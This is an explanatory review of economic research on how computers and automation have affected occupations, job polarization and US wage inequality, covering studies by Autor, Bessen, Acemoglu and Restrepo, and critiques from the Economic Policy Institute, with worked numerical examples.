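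But average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if firms let their least skilled, lowest-paid bookkeepers go first. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real changes in what the occupation pays, but their data were not precise enough. They also acknowledge that demand for bookkeeping may have reached a limit, since a firm needs only one set of accounts however cheap they become. In their model, an occupation that comes to require more expertise keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to other occupations. But the number of accounting clerks fell by a third while the workforce grew, so limited demand probably played a part.

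### Testing the theory on 303 occupations

To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure the expertise involved in thousands of tasks. Specialists develop their own vocabulary, so a description containing words that are rare in general but common in one subject probably refers to expert work. "Elasticity" is such a word because it suggests that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about almost anything.

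The scores come from a guide to word frequency in 60,000 samples of texts used in American schools and colleges. "Luminance" scores 69.5 and "color", which is almost a thousand times more common, scores 39. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Simple words such as "mop" can score too high because they are rare in school texts, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that American nine-year-olds know. Managers still score too low, because their job descriptions contain plain phrases such as "prepare plans". Even so, the score alone accounts for 32% of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49% in 2018.

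They then used a language model to compare the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018, matching descriptions with similar meanings. A 1977 task with no close match counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match counts as added. For file clerks, punching data onto cards was removed and entering data into a computer was added. Some people would call these the same task done on a different machine, so the method may overstate how much work has changed.

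Between 1980 and 2018, pay and employment generally moved as the theory predicts. If an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew about 1.8% more than pay in similar occupations, and its employment grew about 5% less. The number of tasks mattered separately. An occupation whose number of tasks rose by 10% had about 3% more pay and 14% more employment. Occupations varied widely around these averages, and changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for the other factors.

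The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, for instance if employers add expert tasks to jobs that already pay well. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise score would have changed if the occupation had lost all the routine tasks it contained in 1977. This prediction doesn't depend on anything that happened later. Relative to other jobs, pay rose in occupations predicted to become more expert and fell in those predicted to become less expert.

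The evidence on employment is weaker. The prediction had no significant relationship with job growth until Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk drastically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They excluded these because the theory assumes that every job keeps some tasks machines can't do. But these are some of the clearest cases of automation destroying jobs, and a theory that works only without them is incomplete. The test also leaves out bank tellers, because the researchers classified all of their 1977 tasks as routine.

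### Cash machines and the demand for tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. The explanation depends on how customers respond to lower prices.

Suppose an accountant takes 10 hours to prepare a forecast and charges $50 an hour. At $500 each, clients buy 100 forecasts a year, which is 1,000 hours of work. A spreadsheet halves the time, and the price falls to $250. If clients now buy 150 forecasts a year, accountants work only 750 hours, but if they buy 250, accountants work 1,250 hours, more than before the software. For small changes, employment grows if a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%.

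In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen describes how machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought much more of the cheaper cloth. He makes a similar argument about cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of full-time-equivalent teller jobs grew by 2% a year after 2000, faster than the labour force.

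Over the longer period, the number of tellers rose but their share of the workforce fell. *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026), published by CCIA, a lobby group for computer and communications companies, reports that the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, while banks installed some 400,000 cash machines. Total US employment grew by roughly a third over the same years. Banks also had reasons other than cash machines to open branches. Congress removed most of the barriers to branches in other states in 1994, and Bessen notes that deregulation had helped to raise bank employment in the 1970s and early 1980s.

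The number of tellers fell in the 2010s. CCIA attributes this to mobile banking, which gave customers fewer reasons to visit a branch, but does not test this explanation. If CCIA is right, banking apps reduced the need for branches, whereas cash machines had left most of the branches' business in place. Cash machines are dedicated equipment in the Census Bureau's terms, so the tellers' experience with them would be a poor guide to the effects of software.

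### Computer use and job growth across occupations

Very few occupations disappear because of automation. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, vanished because people stopped wanting the service.

He compared 317 occupations between 1980 and 2013 by the share of workers in each who used a computer on the job. An occupation with the average share, 42%, grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than one with no computer users, after he allowed for how easily firms could move the work abroad. That difference is larger than the average occupation's total growth of 1.2% a year.

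Some of that growth came at the expense of other workers. An occupation grew more slowly when other people in its industry used computers more. In publishing, for example, designers used to send their drawings to typesetters, who produced the finished pages. Desktop publishing software let designers make the pages themselves, so publishers hired more designers and fewer typesetters. Including this effect reduced Bessen's estimate of the net gain from computers to about 0.45 points a year.

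The losses were concentrated in low-paid work. In the quarter of occupations with the lowest wages, only 17% of workers used computers, and the net effect was a loss of about 0.4% of jobs a year. In the best-paid quarter, 70% used them, and employment grew. A typesetter had to learn a different trade to become a designer, so there can be a lot of hardship even when there is a small net gain in jobs.

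Bessen tested whether firms were giving computers to occupations that were already growing, and found that occupations that grew quickly in one decade were no more likely to use computers in the next. This does not rule out a common cause, such as growing demand for the services of educated people, who also happened to work at computers. Computer use is an imperfect measure of automation. It has a correlation of 0.45 with the Labor Department's ratings of how automated each occupation is, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in them. The surveys of computer use also cover only people who still have jobs. If a payroll program replaces a clerk altogether, nobody is left in that job to report using a computer.

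Computers may also have widened pay gaps between people in the same occupation. Bessen suggests that some workers learn to use new software well, while others, who have less to gain from learning it, do not. He estimates that computer use can account for about 45% of the growth between 1990 and 2013 in the gap between the 90th percentile and the median of American wages, and 38% of the growth in the gap between the median and the 10th percentile. This assumes that the link he found between computer use and pay gaps is entirely causal, so the true shares could be much smaller.

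## The decline of middle-wage jobs

Most routine work pays middle wages. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, places it mainly in bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work, which employ middle-skill workers. Bookkeeping pays more than office cleaning because it requires some training, but much of that training teaches rules that software can also follow.

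If computers take over routine tasks but not other work, middle-wage jobs should become a smaller share of employment, and low-wage and high-wage jobs a larger share. Economists call this pattern job polarization. The low-wage share can rise without any new low-wage jobs. Suppose a town has 30 low-wage, 40 middle-wage and 30 high-wage jobs, and software eliminates ten of the middle-wage ones. The 30 low-wage jobs then make up 33% of the remaining 90, up from 30% before.

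The idea caught on partly because it fitted a change in pay that skill-biased technological change could not explain. If technology simply favoured people with more schooling, workers in the middle should have kept pulling ahead of workers at the bottom. In the United States they did so only in the 1980s, according to research by Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney summarized in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen, 2010). The gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile widened then and stayed roughly flat afterwards, while the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew for about thirty years. High-school graduates likewise pulled further ahead of dropouts in the 1980s but not afterwards.

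### Scoring how routine an occupation is

To test the idea, researchers have to decide how routine each occupation is. Autor and the economist David Dorn combined ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* into a single number, the routine-intensity index:

RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

R is an occupation's score for routine tasks, M its score for non-routine manual tasks and A its score for abstract tasks, meaning non-routine mental ones. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. Here is the index for two invented occupations, scored out of 10:

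| | Invoice clerk | Hotel cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (R) | 8 | 2 |
| Manual (M) | 1 | 5 |
| Abstract (A) | 2 | 1 |
| Index | 2.08 − 0 − 0.69 = 1.39 | 0.69 − 1.61 − 0 = −0.92 |

The index can only rank occupations. If examiners scored the same jobs out of 100 instead of 10, every index would fall by 2.3 and the order would stay the same. The index also shifts sharply with small changes to a score near zero. A manager who scores 2 for routine, 1 for manual and 9 for abstract work has an index of −1.5, well below the cleaner's. If an examiner lowers the manual score from 1 to 0.1, the manager's index jumps to 0.8 and the job looks more routine than cleaning, although the manager does as much routine work as before.

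Other researchers classify whole groups of occupations by hand. Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux (2021), in *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level*, count managers, professionals and technicians as abstract, service workers as manual, and sales, clerical, production, craft and repair workers as routine. They prefer this method because the *Dictionary* describes jobs as they were decades ago. But it misclassifies some workers, such as a salesperson who spends the day persuading customers and is counted as routine.

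### Places that began with more routine jobs

Autor and Dorn compared US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. The mainland has 722 of them. According to Michaels and colleagues, Autor and Dorn found that low-skilled service jobs grew faster in zones that had started with a high proportion of routine jobs.

One explanation for the growth in service jobs is that computers raise the incomes of professionals, who then spend more on restaurant meals, childcare and cleaning. Workers have to provide these services in person. If so, pay in service jobs should rise along with their number.

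Bosquet and colleagues used individual census records from 1970 to 2010 to test how the loss of routine jobs affected pay. They divided workers into three groups: those who had never been to college, those with up to three years of college, and those with four years or more. They could not simply compare wages with the local loss of routine jobs, because high local pay gives employers more reason to automate and so might have caused the loss.

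They therefore predicted each zone's loss from its earlier mix of industries and from national trends. Suppose routine jobs fall by 10 percentage points nationally in one industry and by 2 points in every other. A zone with 30% of its workers in the first industry has a predicted loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, while a zone with 10% there has a predicted loss of 2.8 points. Neither prediction depends on what local employers did. The method assumes that zones with a lot of routine industry were not heading for lower wages for other reasons, such as more competition from imports.

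In zones with an initial routine share one standard deviation (5.7 percentage points) higher, wages after ten years were 3.3% lower for workers with no college and 2.5% lower for those with some college. Workers with four or more years of college lost little or nothing. These are differences between zones, so they do not show how much automation lowered wages nationally.

The loss among people with some college matters because many studies count them with college graduates or leave them out. They made up 9.9% of working-age Americans in 1970 and 28.7% in 2017. Over those years, the share of them in routine jobs fell from 45.1% to 32.8%, while the share in manual jobs rose from 18.8% to 32.5%. The share in abstract jobs fell slightly, from 36.1% to 34.6%, even though the number of such jobs was growing across the economy. Some of this may reflect changes in who goes to college. When the group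 was a tenth of the working-age population, its members probably ranked higher among candidates for good jobs than they did when it was more than a quarter.

Workers who lose routine jobs can earn less because they move to worse-paid occupations. Bosquet and colleagues found that such moves between occupations and industries explained less than 10% of the wage effect for workers without college and less than 20% for those with some college. The rest came from falling relative pay within occupations and industries. Routine jobs had paid only slightly more than manual jobs for workers with the same education, so switching to manual work lowered their pay little.

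The more important effect seems to be crowding. If thousands of former bookkeepers become care assistants, employers can fill vacancies at lower wages, and existing care assistants lose too. Contrary to what Autor and Dorn's account would suggest, Bosquet and colleagues found lower pay in manual service jobs as well as routine ones, with the largest losses among young workers.

### Industries that bought more computers

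Michaels and colleagues had direct records of what firms spent on computers, which comparisons of towns and occupations lack. Using data on industries in the United States, Japan and nine European countries between 1980 and 2004, they measured each industry's stock of information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, communications equipment and software, relative to its value added.

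For each industry, they then calculated the share of the wage bill that went to workers with high, middling and low education. If a bank pays $100 million in wages and $30 million goes to graduates, the graduates' share is 30%. This share rises if the bank hires more graduates or pays them more, so it measures demand better than a head count does. In most of the countries, the high group consisted of college graduates. In the United States, the middle group included both high-school graduates and people with some college.

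For each extra percentage point that an industry's ICT stock rose as a share of value added, the middle group's share of wages fell by about 0.8 points relative to other industries, and the high group's share rose by about 0.5 points. The low group's share did not change significantly. This is what the routine-task model predicts, since many of the least educated do non-routine manual work.

The average share of the wage bill going to workers with a middle level of education rose by 8.7 points over the period, from 51.1%, as more people finished school. Michaels and colleagues argue that the extra supply of these workers hid a fall in relative demand for them. The share grew more slowly after 1986 and fell between 1998 and 2004. In the United States, it fell faster in those years than the share of the least educated.

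The link with ICT appeared in every country taken separately, at least for the middle group. Britain had both the largest growth in ICT and the largest rise in the high group's share, 16.5 percentage points. Some evidence suggests that American employers adjusted wages while employers in continental Europe adjusted hours of work, as would be expected if European wages are less flexible.

It is much less clear how much of the growth in demand for graduates came from computers. The simplest estimate puts the contribution of ICT at 13.2%, and adding other controls lowers it to 8.5%. But errors in measuring ICT would make its effect look too small. To correct for this, Michaels and colleagues used each industry's computer intensity in the United States in 1980 to predict its later growth in ICT in all eleven countries, which raised the estimate to between 22% and 28%. The abstract of the published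 article, *Has ICT polarized skill demand?*, still puts technology's contribution at up to a quarter.

Trade was a weaker explanation for the decline than it first appeared. Industries with more imports and exports had also moved away from middle-educated workers, but the link became small and statistically insignificant once Michaels and colleagues accounted for research and development spending. They note that trade might still matter indirectly if foreign competition pushes firms to innovate.

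A weakness of the design is that every result became insignificant when Michaels and colleagues added controls for each industry, so that they were comparing, for example, banking in one country with banking in another. They take this to mean that the same industries upgraded everywhere. The evidence therefore comes from comparing industries such as finance and farming, which differ in many ways besides their use of computers. The link was stronger when they looked only at farming and manufacturing, so a few computer-heavy services cannot account for it. They describe their results as conditional correlations.

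Jerbashian (2019), in *Automation and Job Polarization*, found a similar pattern in ten Western European countries. As information technology became cheaper, the share of middle-wage jobs fell and the share of high-wage jobs rose in industries that depended more on it, compared with industries that depended on it less.

*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) reports that employment in 16 Western European countries shifted from middle-wage jobs to high- and low-wage jobs between 1993 and 2010. This happened both within industries, as when a bank replaces clerks with analysts, and between them, as industries with many routine jobs shrank. The paper's model, which combines routine-biased technological change (technology replacing routine tasks) with offshoring (moving work abroad), can explain much of both shifts.

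*Explaining Job Polarization* (2011), an earlier version of the research, finds that routine-biased technological change was the most important cause of job polarization, that offshoring played some role, and that differences in how countries set wages mattered little. Shifts in what people bought softened the effects, much as demand for cheaper cloth kept weavers in work in the nineteenth century.

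### Routine jobs and recessions

Software spread fairly steadily from year to year, but according to Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, essentially all of the loss of routine jobs over 35 years happened in economic downturns. They connect this with jobless recoveries, in which output recovers from a recession but employment lags far behind. The routine jobs that did not come back can account for the slow recoveries in total employment.

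One likely reason is that a growing firm can find other work for the people whose tasks it has automated. Takeovers had nearly tripled the number of cheques at Cabot Bank, so it laid nobody off in its deposit department. A firm whose sales are falling has no other work to give its clerks, so it dismisses them. When business returns, it may find that the software it already owns can handle the extra invoices.

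When middle-wage jobs disappear during a recession, it is hard to tell whether technology was the cause. An office that bought accounting software in 2004 and cut its staff in 2009 would attribute the cuts to the recession. Recession losses can also be mistaken for the effects of technology, because construction and manufacturing employ many of the workers whom economists classify as routine, and both industries shrink in recessions regardless of technology. The failure of these jobs to return is better evidence of a lasting change than the losses are, but it does not identify computers as the cause, since a factory that closes in a recession may reopen abroad.

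### Did low-wage jobs grow?

The evidence that middle-wage jobs declined is much stronger than the evidence that low-wage jobs grew. In Bosquet and colleagues' figures for the United States, routine occupations fell from 42.9% of jobs in 1970 to 26.1% in 2017, while abstract occupations, which are well paid, rose from 25.8% to 43.1%. That leaves manual occupations, the only other category, at about 31% in both years, but the people who held these jobs had more schooling than their predecessors.

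An analysis on VoxEU, a website where economists publish short research summaries, makes a similar objection for Europe. It ranks occupations in Britain, Germany, Spain and Sweden by median earnings and divides them into five groups. Between 1992 and 2015, the best-paid group's share of jobs grew by 9 to 12 percentage points in all four countries. The worst-paid group's share grew in Britain but shrank by 3 to 5 points in the other three countries. Only Britain's job market therefore polarized, while the others shifted toward better-paid jobs.

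These results depend on how researchers rank and group jobs. If office clerks fall just inside the bottom fifth of jobs in one country and just above it in another, the same loss of clerks will look like upgrading in the first and a shrinking middle in the second. Even in Britain, the polarization disappears when jobs are ranked by education or prestige instead of pay. But clerks and production workers lost ground in all four countries, which is the part of the pattern the routine-task model explains most directly. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that low-skill and high-skill jobs gained ground in many countries but not all.

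Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, doubts that the pattern continued in the United States after 2000. In *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, he writes that occupations in the upper half of the pay scale grew no faster in the 2000s than those in the lower half. Occupations that use abstract reasoning, which computers were supposed to benefit, did not expand between 2000 and 2006 or between 2006 and 2009.

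These figures are evidence against the claim that computers kept raising demand for high-wage workers. They are weaker evidence against the claim that routine jobs kept disappearing, because clerks can still lose work in a decade when high-wage jobs stop growing. Mishel attributes the weak job growth of the 2000s to slow economic growth after two asset bubbles burst.

### Can the loss of middle-wage jobs explain wages?

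Researchers disagree more about pay. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) argue in *Don't Blame the Robots* that neither skill-biased technological change nor job polarization explains the main patterns in American wages since the late 1970s.

In a short post, Schmitt (2013) notes that high-wage occupations grew and middle-wage occupations shrank almost continuously from the 1950s. Wages grew quickly for nearly everyone until the 1970s, then became much more unequal from the 1980s. Schmitt argues that such a steady shift in occupations cannot explain the change in wage growth.

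A steady loss of routine jobs could still have different effects in different decades if other conditions changed. A typist who lost a job in 1985 had to look for work in a slower-growing economy with weaker unions than one who lost a job in 1960. But anyone who makes this reply accepts much of Schmitt's argument, because the weaker unions and slower growth then share responsibility for the wage losses.

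Polarization can explain why low-wage workers stopped falling behind the middle, but not why the wage gap between college graduates and other workers grew so slowly just as computers spread fastest. Autor reports that information processing equipment and software rose from about 8% of private business investment in buildings and equipment in 1950 to more than 30% in 2012, with the largest jump between 1990 and 2000. Yet by Mishel's figures, the college wage gap grew by only about 5 points in the two decades after 1995, a third as much as in the previous 16 years.

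Researchers usually show polarization by ranking occupations by their initial pay and plotting how much each grew, which should give a U-shaped line. In a summary from the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and colleagues report that the line is not always U-shaped in the government's household survey, and that it always fits the individual occupations poorly. They also found that changes in occupations' shares of employment explained only about 1% of the differences in wage growth in each of three periods between 1979 and 2007.

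Average pay is a poor guide to changes in demand, however, because it also rises when the least skilled workers leave an occupation, as may have happened among the accounting clerks. Household surveys in Britain and Germany that follow the same men for years make it possible to correct for who moved in and out. With that correction, pay for a given quality of work rose most in the groups of occupations that were growing and least in those that were shrinking, as would be expected if demand were driving the changes.

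The strongest evidence from Schmitt, Mishel and Shierholz comes from comparing pay in more than 250 occupations. If polarization were driving wage inequality, differences in pay between occupations should account for a growing part of it. The researchers found that those differences accounted for a smaller part in the 2000s than in earlier periods, for both women and men. Most of the increase in inequality was between people in the same occupation.

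This is a serious objection to the version of the theory in which inequality grows because people move from good jobs to bad ones. Bosquet and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about those moves from their own data, but they disagree about what it implies. If displaced workers crowd into the remaining occupations, automation will lower pay within those occupations, and comparing average pay across occupations will not reveal it. Work can also change under the same job title, as Atalay and colleagues found in newspaper job advertisements.

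The crowding explanation is harder to test because weaker unions or a lower real minimum wage would also reduce pay within occupations. Bosquet and colleagues compared commuting zones and found that pay fell further in those with more routine jobs. The federal minimum wage fell in real terms in every zone in the 1980s, so it cannot by itself explain this difference unless the zones with more routine jobs also had more workers close to the minimum.

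Autor cites a poll of leading American academic economists in which 43% agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated over the previous decade, and 28% disagreed. Autor, who was on the panel, was surprised that so many agreed.

The loss of middle-wage jobs does little to explain the very highest incomes, where the gains since 1980 have been largest. Mishel and the economist Josh Bivens attribute about two-thirds of the rise in top incomes to executive pay and to growth and higher pay in finance. Finance was among the industries where ICT grew fastest in Michaels and colleagues' data, so computers may have contributed to some of those gains.

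## How much of the rise in wage inequality automation explains

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Comparing the pay of different occupations would miss any wage losses among people who change occupations, so they compared groups of people instead. For example, if software pushes women with a high-school education out of bookkeeping and into lower-paid shop work, that group's average wage falls. The estimate depends on a model of who does which task.

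### Giving each task to the cheapest performer

In the model, firms produce goods by completing tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the fibres, weaving and dyeing the cloth, and advertising and shipping the shirt. Firms assign each task to whichever group of workers or type of machine can do it at the lowest cost per unit.

Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and processes 10 invoices in that time, at $2 each. An accountant earns $45 an hour and processes 15, at $3 each. A computer system would cost $4 an invoice, so the firm uses clerks. Ten years later, the system costs 50 cents an invoice, and the firm switches to it. The clerks are as good at the work as before, but they could win it back only by accepting less than $5 an hour.

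A group's task displacement is the share of its tasks that it loses in this way, with more weight on the tasks that matter more to production. If nothing else changes the group's productivity, its real wage changes as follows:

wage change = (growth in output − task displacement) ÷ λ

λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set to one in their main estimates. If clerks did ten equally important tasks and software takes over two, their task displacement is 20%. If the economy's output grows 3% over the same period, the clerks' real wage falls about 17%, while groups that lost no tasks gain 3%.

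Technology that only makes skilled workers more productive takes no tasks from anyone. A program that helps tax accountants find the right rule, for example, makes them better at work they already do. The economy produces more, which raises demand for everyone's work, so clerks earn more too. Each accountant gets through more work, but the extra supply lowers the price of that work, so accountants gain relative to clerks only if λ is above one. Technology of this kind can widen the pay gap, but it does not easily explain why the least educated men earned less in 2017 than in 1980. Automation can lower a group's real wage, because the group's losses from displacement can exceed its gains from higher output.

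The two kinds of technology also differ in how much they raise productivity. If accountants earn 20% of national income and become 10% more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by 2%. If clerks earn 5% of national income and software takes over a fifth of their tasks at 10% lower cost, the economy's productivity rises by only 0.1% (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1), even though the clerks' relative wage falls by about a fifth.

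### Measuring the tasks each group lost

No official statistics record which tasks machines took from which workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worked backwards from the labour share, which falls when an industry hands tasks to machines. They assumed that only routine tasks can be automated and that, within an industry, every group loses its routine tasks at the same rate. A group's task displacement is then the sum, over all industries, of

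(share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (its relative specialization in routine jobs there) × (the automation-driven fall in the industry's labour share)

Relative specialization compares the group with everyone else in the industry. If routine jobs provide 45% of the group's pay in an industry but 30% of all pay there, the figure is 1.5. The following invented group works in two industries:

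| | Share of the group's pay | Relative specialization in routine jobs | Automation-driven fall in labour share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| Retail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Total | | | | 0.204 |

The group has lost about a fifth of its tasks, nearly all of them in car parts. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a slope of −1.36 between task displacement and wages, so this group's wage would end up about 28 log points (0.204 × 1.36), or about 24%, below that of a similar group that lost no tasks.

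The data cover 49 industries and 500 groups of Americans, defined by sex, five levels of education, five age bands, five racial or ethnic categories and whether people were born in the United States. Wages come from the 1980 census and surveys between 2014 and 2018. The researchers used each group's 1980 mix of industries and routine jobs, so that workers' later reactions to automation could not affect the measure.

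An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as rising markups. To isolate automation's part, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how closely changes in labour shares between 1987 and 2016 followed the adoption of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. Their preferred measure counts only the fall that adoption predicts. This fall was large in car making, primary metals, and computers and electronics, but also in legal services and computer services, which use few robots. A simpler version counts the whole fall in the labour share, and the two versions rank the 500 groups almost identically.

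### Displacement and wages across 500 groups

Some groups of workers lost about 25% of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, and others lost almost none. Real wages fell by 12% in the fifth of groups that lost the most tasks and grew by about 26% in the groups that lost the fewest. Groups that earned middle wages in 1980 lost the largest share of their tasks, which fits the decline of middle-wage jobs.

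Without controls, displacement accounts for 67% of the variation in wage growth between groups when the measure uses the whole fall in the labour share. With controls for education, sex, manufacturing work and the growth of each group's industries, the figure is 55%, or 53% using only the part of the fall that adoption predicts. For example, if there were only two groups, and one group's wages grew 20 points faster than the other's, displacement would account for 50% of the variation if it predicted a gap of 10 points. The education and sex variables, which represent skill-biased technological change in this analysis, account for about 10%.

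Acemoglu and Restrepo found no significant link between a group's task losses after 1980 and its wage growth between 1950 and 1980. Wages grew by about 50% in those decades, including among the groups that later lost the most tasks, so a decline that began before 1980 is unlikely to explain why those groups fell behind. This does not show that earlier automation was harmless, because the measure covers only tasks lost after 1980.

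*Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) uses two further variables to separate the effects of automation from general trouble in particular industries or kinds of work. One measures how much of a group's pay came from industries with falling labour shares, whatever work its members did there. The other measures how much the group specialized in routine jobs, whatever the industry. Neither explained wage changes once the analysis included task displacement. The groups that fell behind had done routine work in the industries that were automating. This is the best evidence in the study that the wage losses were linked to task displacement, because a general decline in manual or clerical work would have hurt routine workers in every industry.

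The estimated slope is steeper than the model predicts. With λ equal to one, a group that loses 10% of its tasks should fall 10 log points behind in wages, but the estimated gap is nearly 14. The slope's standard error is 0.21, so the model's prediction is just inside the usual margin of error. The measure of task losses may miss some of them, or it may pick up other causes of low pay among the same people.

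### Effects on the whole economy

Comparisons between groups cannot show whether automation made anyone poorer in absolute terms, because they leave out any gain that all groups share. They also miss the effect on other workers when displaced workers crowd into their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect. To include both it and the shared gains, they estimated how strongly groups compete with one another, assuming that this depends on how similar the groups are, and added earlier researchers' estimates of how much automation cuts costs.

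In this fuller calculation, automation accounts for about half of the changes in the wage structure and 80% of the rise in the college premium. It lowered the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8%, more than half of the 15% fall in their earnings since 1980, and those of women without one by 2.3%. Automation raised the economy's productivity by only 3.4% over the 36 years, or about 0.1% a year. This small gain partly results from the cost savings the calculation assumes, so it is not independent evidence that automation brought little growth.

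### Software and robots within the estimate

Software makes up more of the estimate for automation as a whole than public discussion of robots would suggest. In the industry data, robot adoption alone accounts for 18% of the variation in labour share changes, and specialized software and dedicated machinery together account for 32%. All three technologies account for 45%, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The separate figures add up to 50% rather than 45% because industries that adopted more robots also tended to adopt more of the other two technologies.

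Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effect on wages for one technology at a time, using only the differences in displacement that the technology predicted (a method called instrumental variables). With all three technologies together, the slope was −1.23 and displacement explained 50% of wage changes. The separate slopes for robots, software and dedicated machinery were similar and did not differ significantly. When they added the variables for routine work and falling labour shares, the estimates based only on robots or only on machinery became less precise.

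Similar slopes mean that a group that loses a tenth of its tasks sees about the same fall in wages whether software or robots take them over. Software and robots may still have taken over different numbers of tasks. The method also cannot show which workers within an industry lost tasks to which technology. If a car maker installs welding robots and its labour share falls, the formula assigns the loss to everyone in a routine job there, so payroll clerks appear to lose tasks at the same rate as welders. The software estimate likewise depends on which industries adopted more software and does not identify whose work the software took over.

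In this analysis, moving work abroad affects wages much as automation does, since workers lose their tasks either way. Offshoring explains about 12% of the wage changes when considered on its own, but only 2% of the variation in industry labour shares.

### Doubtful assumptions

Limiting the analysis to routine tasks suits the period, since Acemoglu and Restrepo report that artificial intelligence spread widely in the United States only after 2015. Other ways of identifying automatable tasks gave very similar results. Demand for routine work also fell most in the industries where automation reduced the labour share most. The assumption that all routine work within an industry disappears at the same rate is harder to accept, since Cabot Bank's software, for example, read the amounts on cheques but did not remove staples.

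The data also have gaps. Acemoglu and Restrepo lacked figures for government workers, so they assumed that none of them lost tasks to automation, although governments can use payroll software just as factories do. Their labour share data start in 1987 and their robot data in 1993, and they scaled up the changes to cover 36 years, which assumes that automation followed the same pattern in the early 1980s as it did later. Inequality was already growing quickly then, so the measure relies on extrapolation for an important part of the period. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar results for shorter periods.

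They also tested other possible causes industry by industry. Once they included the three automation technologies, changes in markups, sales concentration, Chinese imports and union membership had no sizable effect on an industry's labour share. These controls work less well for causes that cut across industries, such as the fall in the real value of the federal minimum wage, which reduced pay in restaurants and warehouses alike. That fall would show up in the pay of low-wage groups, so a version of the analysis that controls for each group's initial wage should partly capture its effect.

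### The Economic Policy Institute's case

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), which published *Don't Blame the Robots*, has disputed the link between automation and inequality for many years. In an EPI press release about an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, Mishel and Bivens blamed inequality on policy decisions about trade, unions, labour standards and unemployment. They credited the paper with a "high-quality estimate" and aimed their criticism at the media coverage.

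EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* presents the case in more detail. It criticizes explanations based on skill-biased technological change and job polarization, so only some of its objections apply to task displacement.

One objection concerns timing. The college premium grew by about 1.00 log point a year between 1979 and 2000 but by only 0.13 points a year between 2000 and 2019. The gap between the 95th percentile and the median wage grew faster in the second period, by 1.00 log point a year compared with 0.76 in the first. EPI concludes that the college premium, which barely grew after 2000, cannot explain the faster growth in inequality at the top.

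This objection applies only partly to task displacement, which Acemoglu and Restrepo linked to wage losses within education groups as well as between them. It does apply to their claim that automation explains 80% of the rise in the college premium. By EPI's figures, nearly nine-tenths of that rise came before 2000, so automation must have widened the premium mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. If firms kept automating at the same pace after that, something must have offset the effect.

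EPI doubts that they did. It reports that growth in software investment slowed from about 16% a year in 1973–2002 to 6.5% in 2002–2007 and 4.2% in 2007–2016. Labour productivity growth also slowed, from 3.3% a year in 1995–2002 to 1.3% in 2007–2016. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, find that the share of total employment that moved between 250 occupations fell from 13.2% in the 1970s to just over 9% in both the 1980s and the 1990s, and to 6.3% in the 2000s.

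In the task model, automation can displace many workers while adding little to productivity, so the slow productivity growth that EPI cites is not clear evidence that firms were automating slowly. The occupational figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because software can change what a bookkeeper does without changing the bookkeeper's occupation. The slowdown in software investment is harder to dismiss. Software spending was still growing after 2002, so firms could have gone on automating, but that growth is weak support for the idea that software drove the faster rise in top-half inequality after 2000.

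EPI also argues, much as Schmitt does about occupations, that automation must speed up to raise inequality, because it continued through the 1950s and 1960s without doing so. In the task model, automation can raise inequality without speeding up. Before 1980, it could have taken tasks more evenly from different groups of workers, or output could have grown fast enough to make up for the losses. But Acemoglu and Restrepo did not measure displacement in those decades, so these explanations remain untested.

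### Employer power and the wage premium

Bivens and Zipperer trace the disagreement to different assumptions about the labour market. If employers and workers compete on equal terms, supply and demand set wages, so a large fall in one group's pay must mean that demand for its work fell or its numbers grew. Economists who assume this naturally look for a technology that reduced demand. But changing jobs is hard, because people have to search for work, rearrange childcare and perhaps switch health insurance. Employers can therefore pay less than competition would otherwise force them to, and wages depend on unions, the minimum wage and how easily people can find other work.

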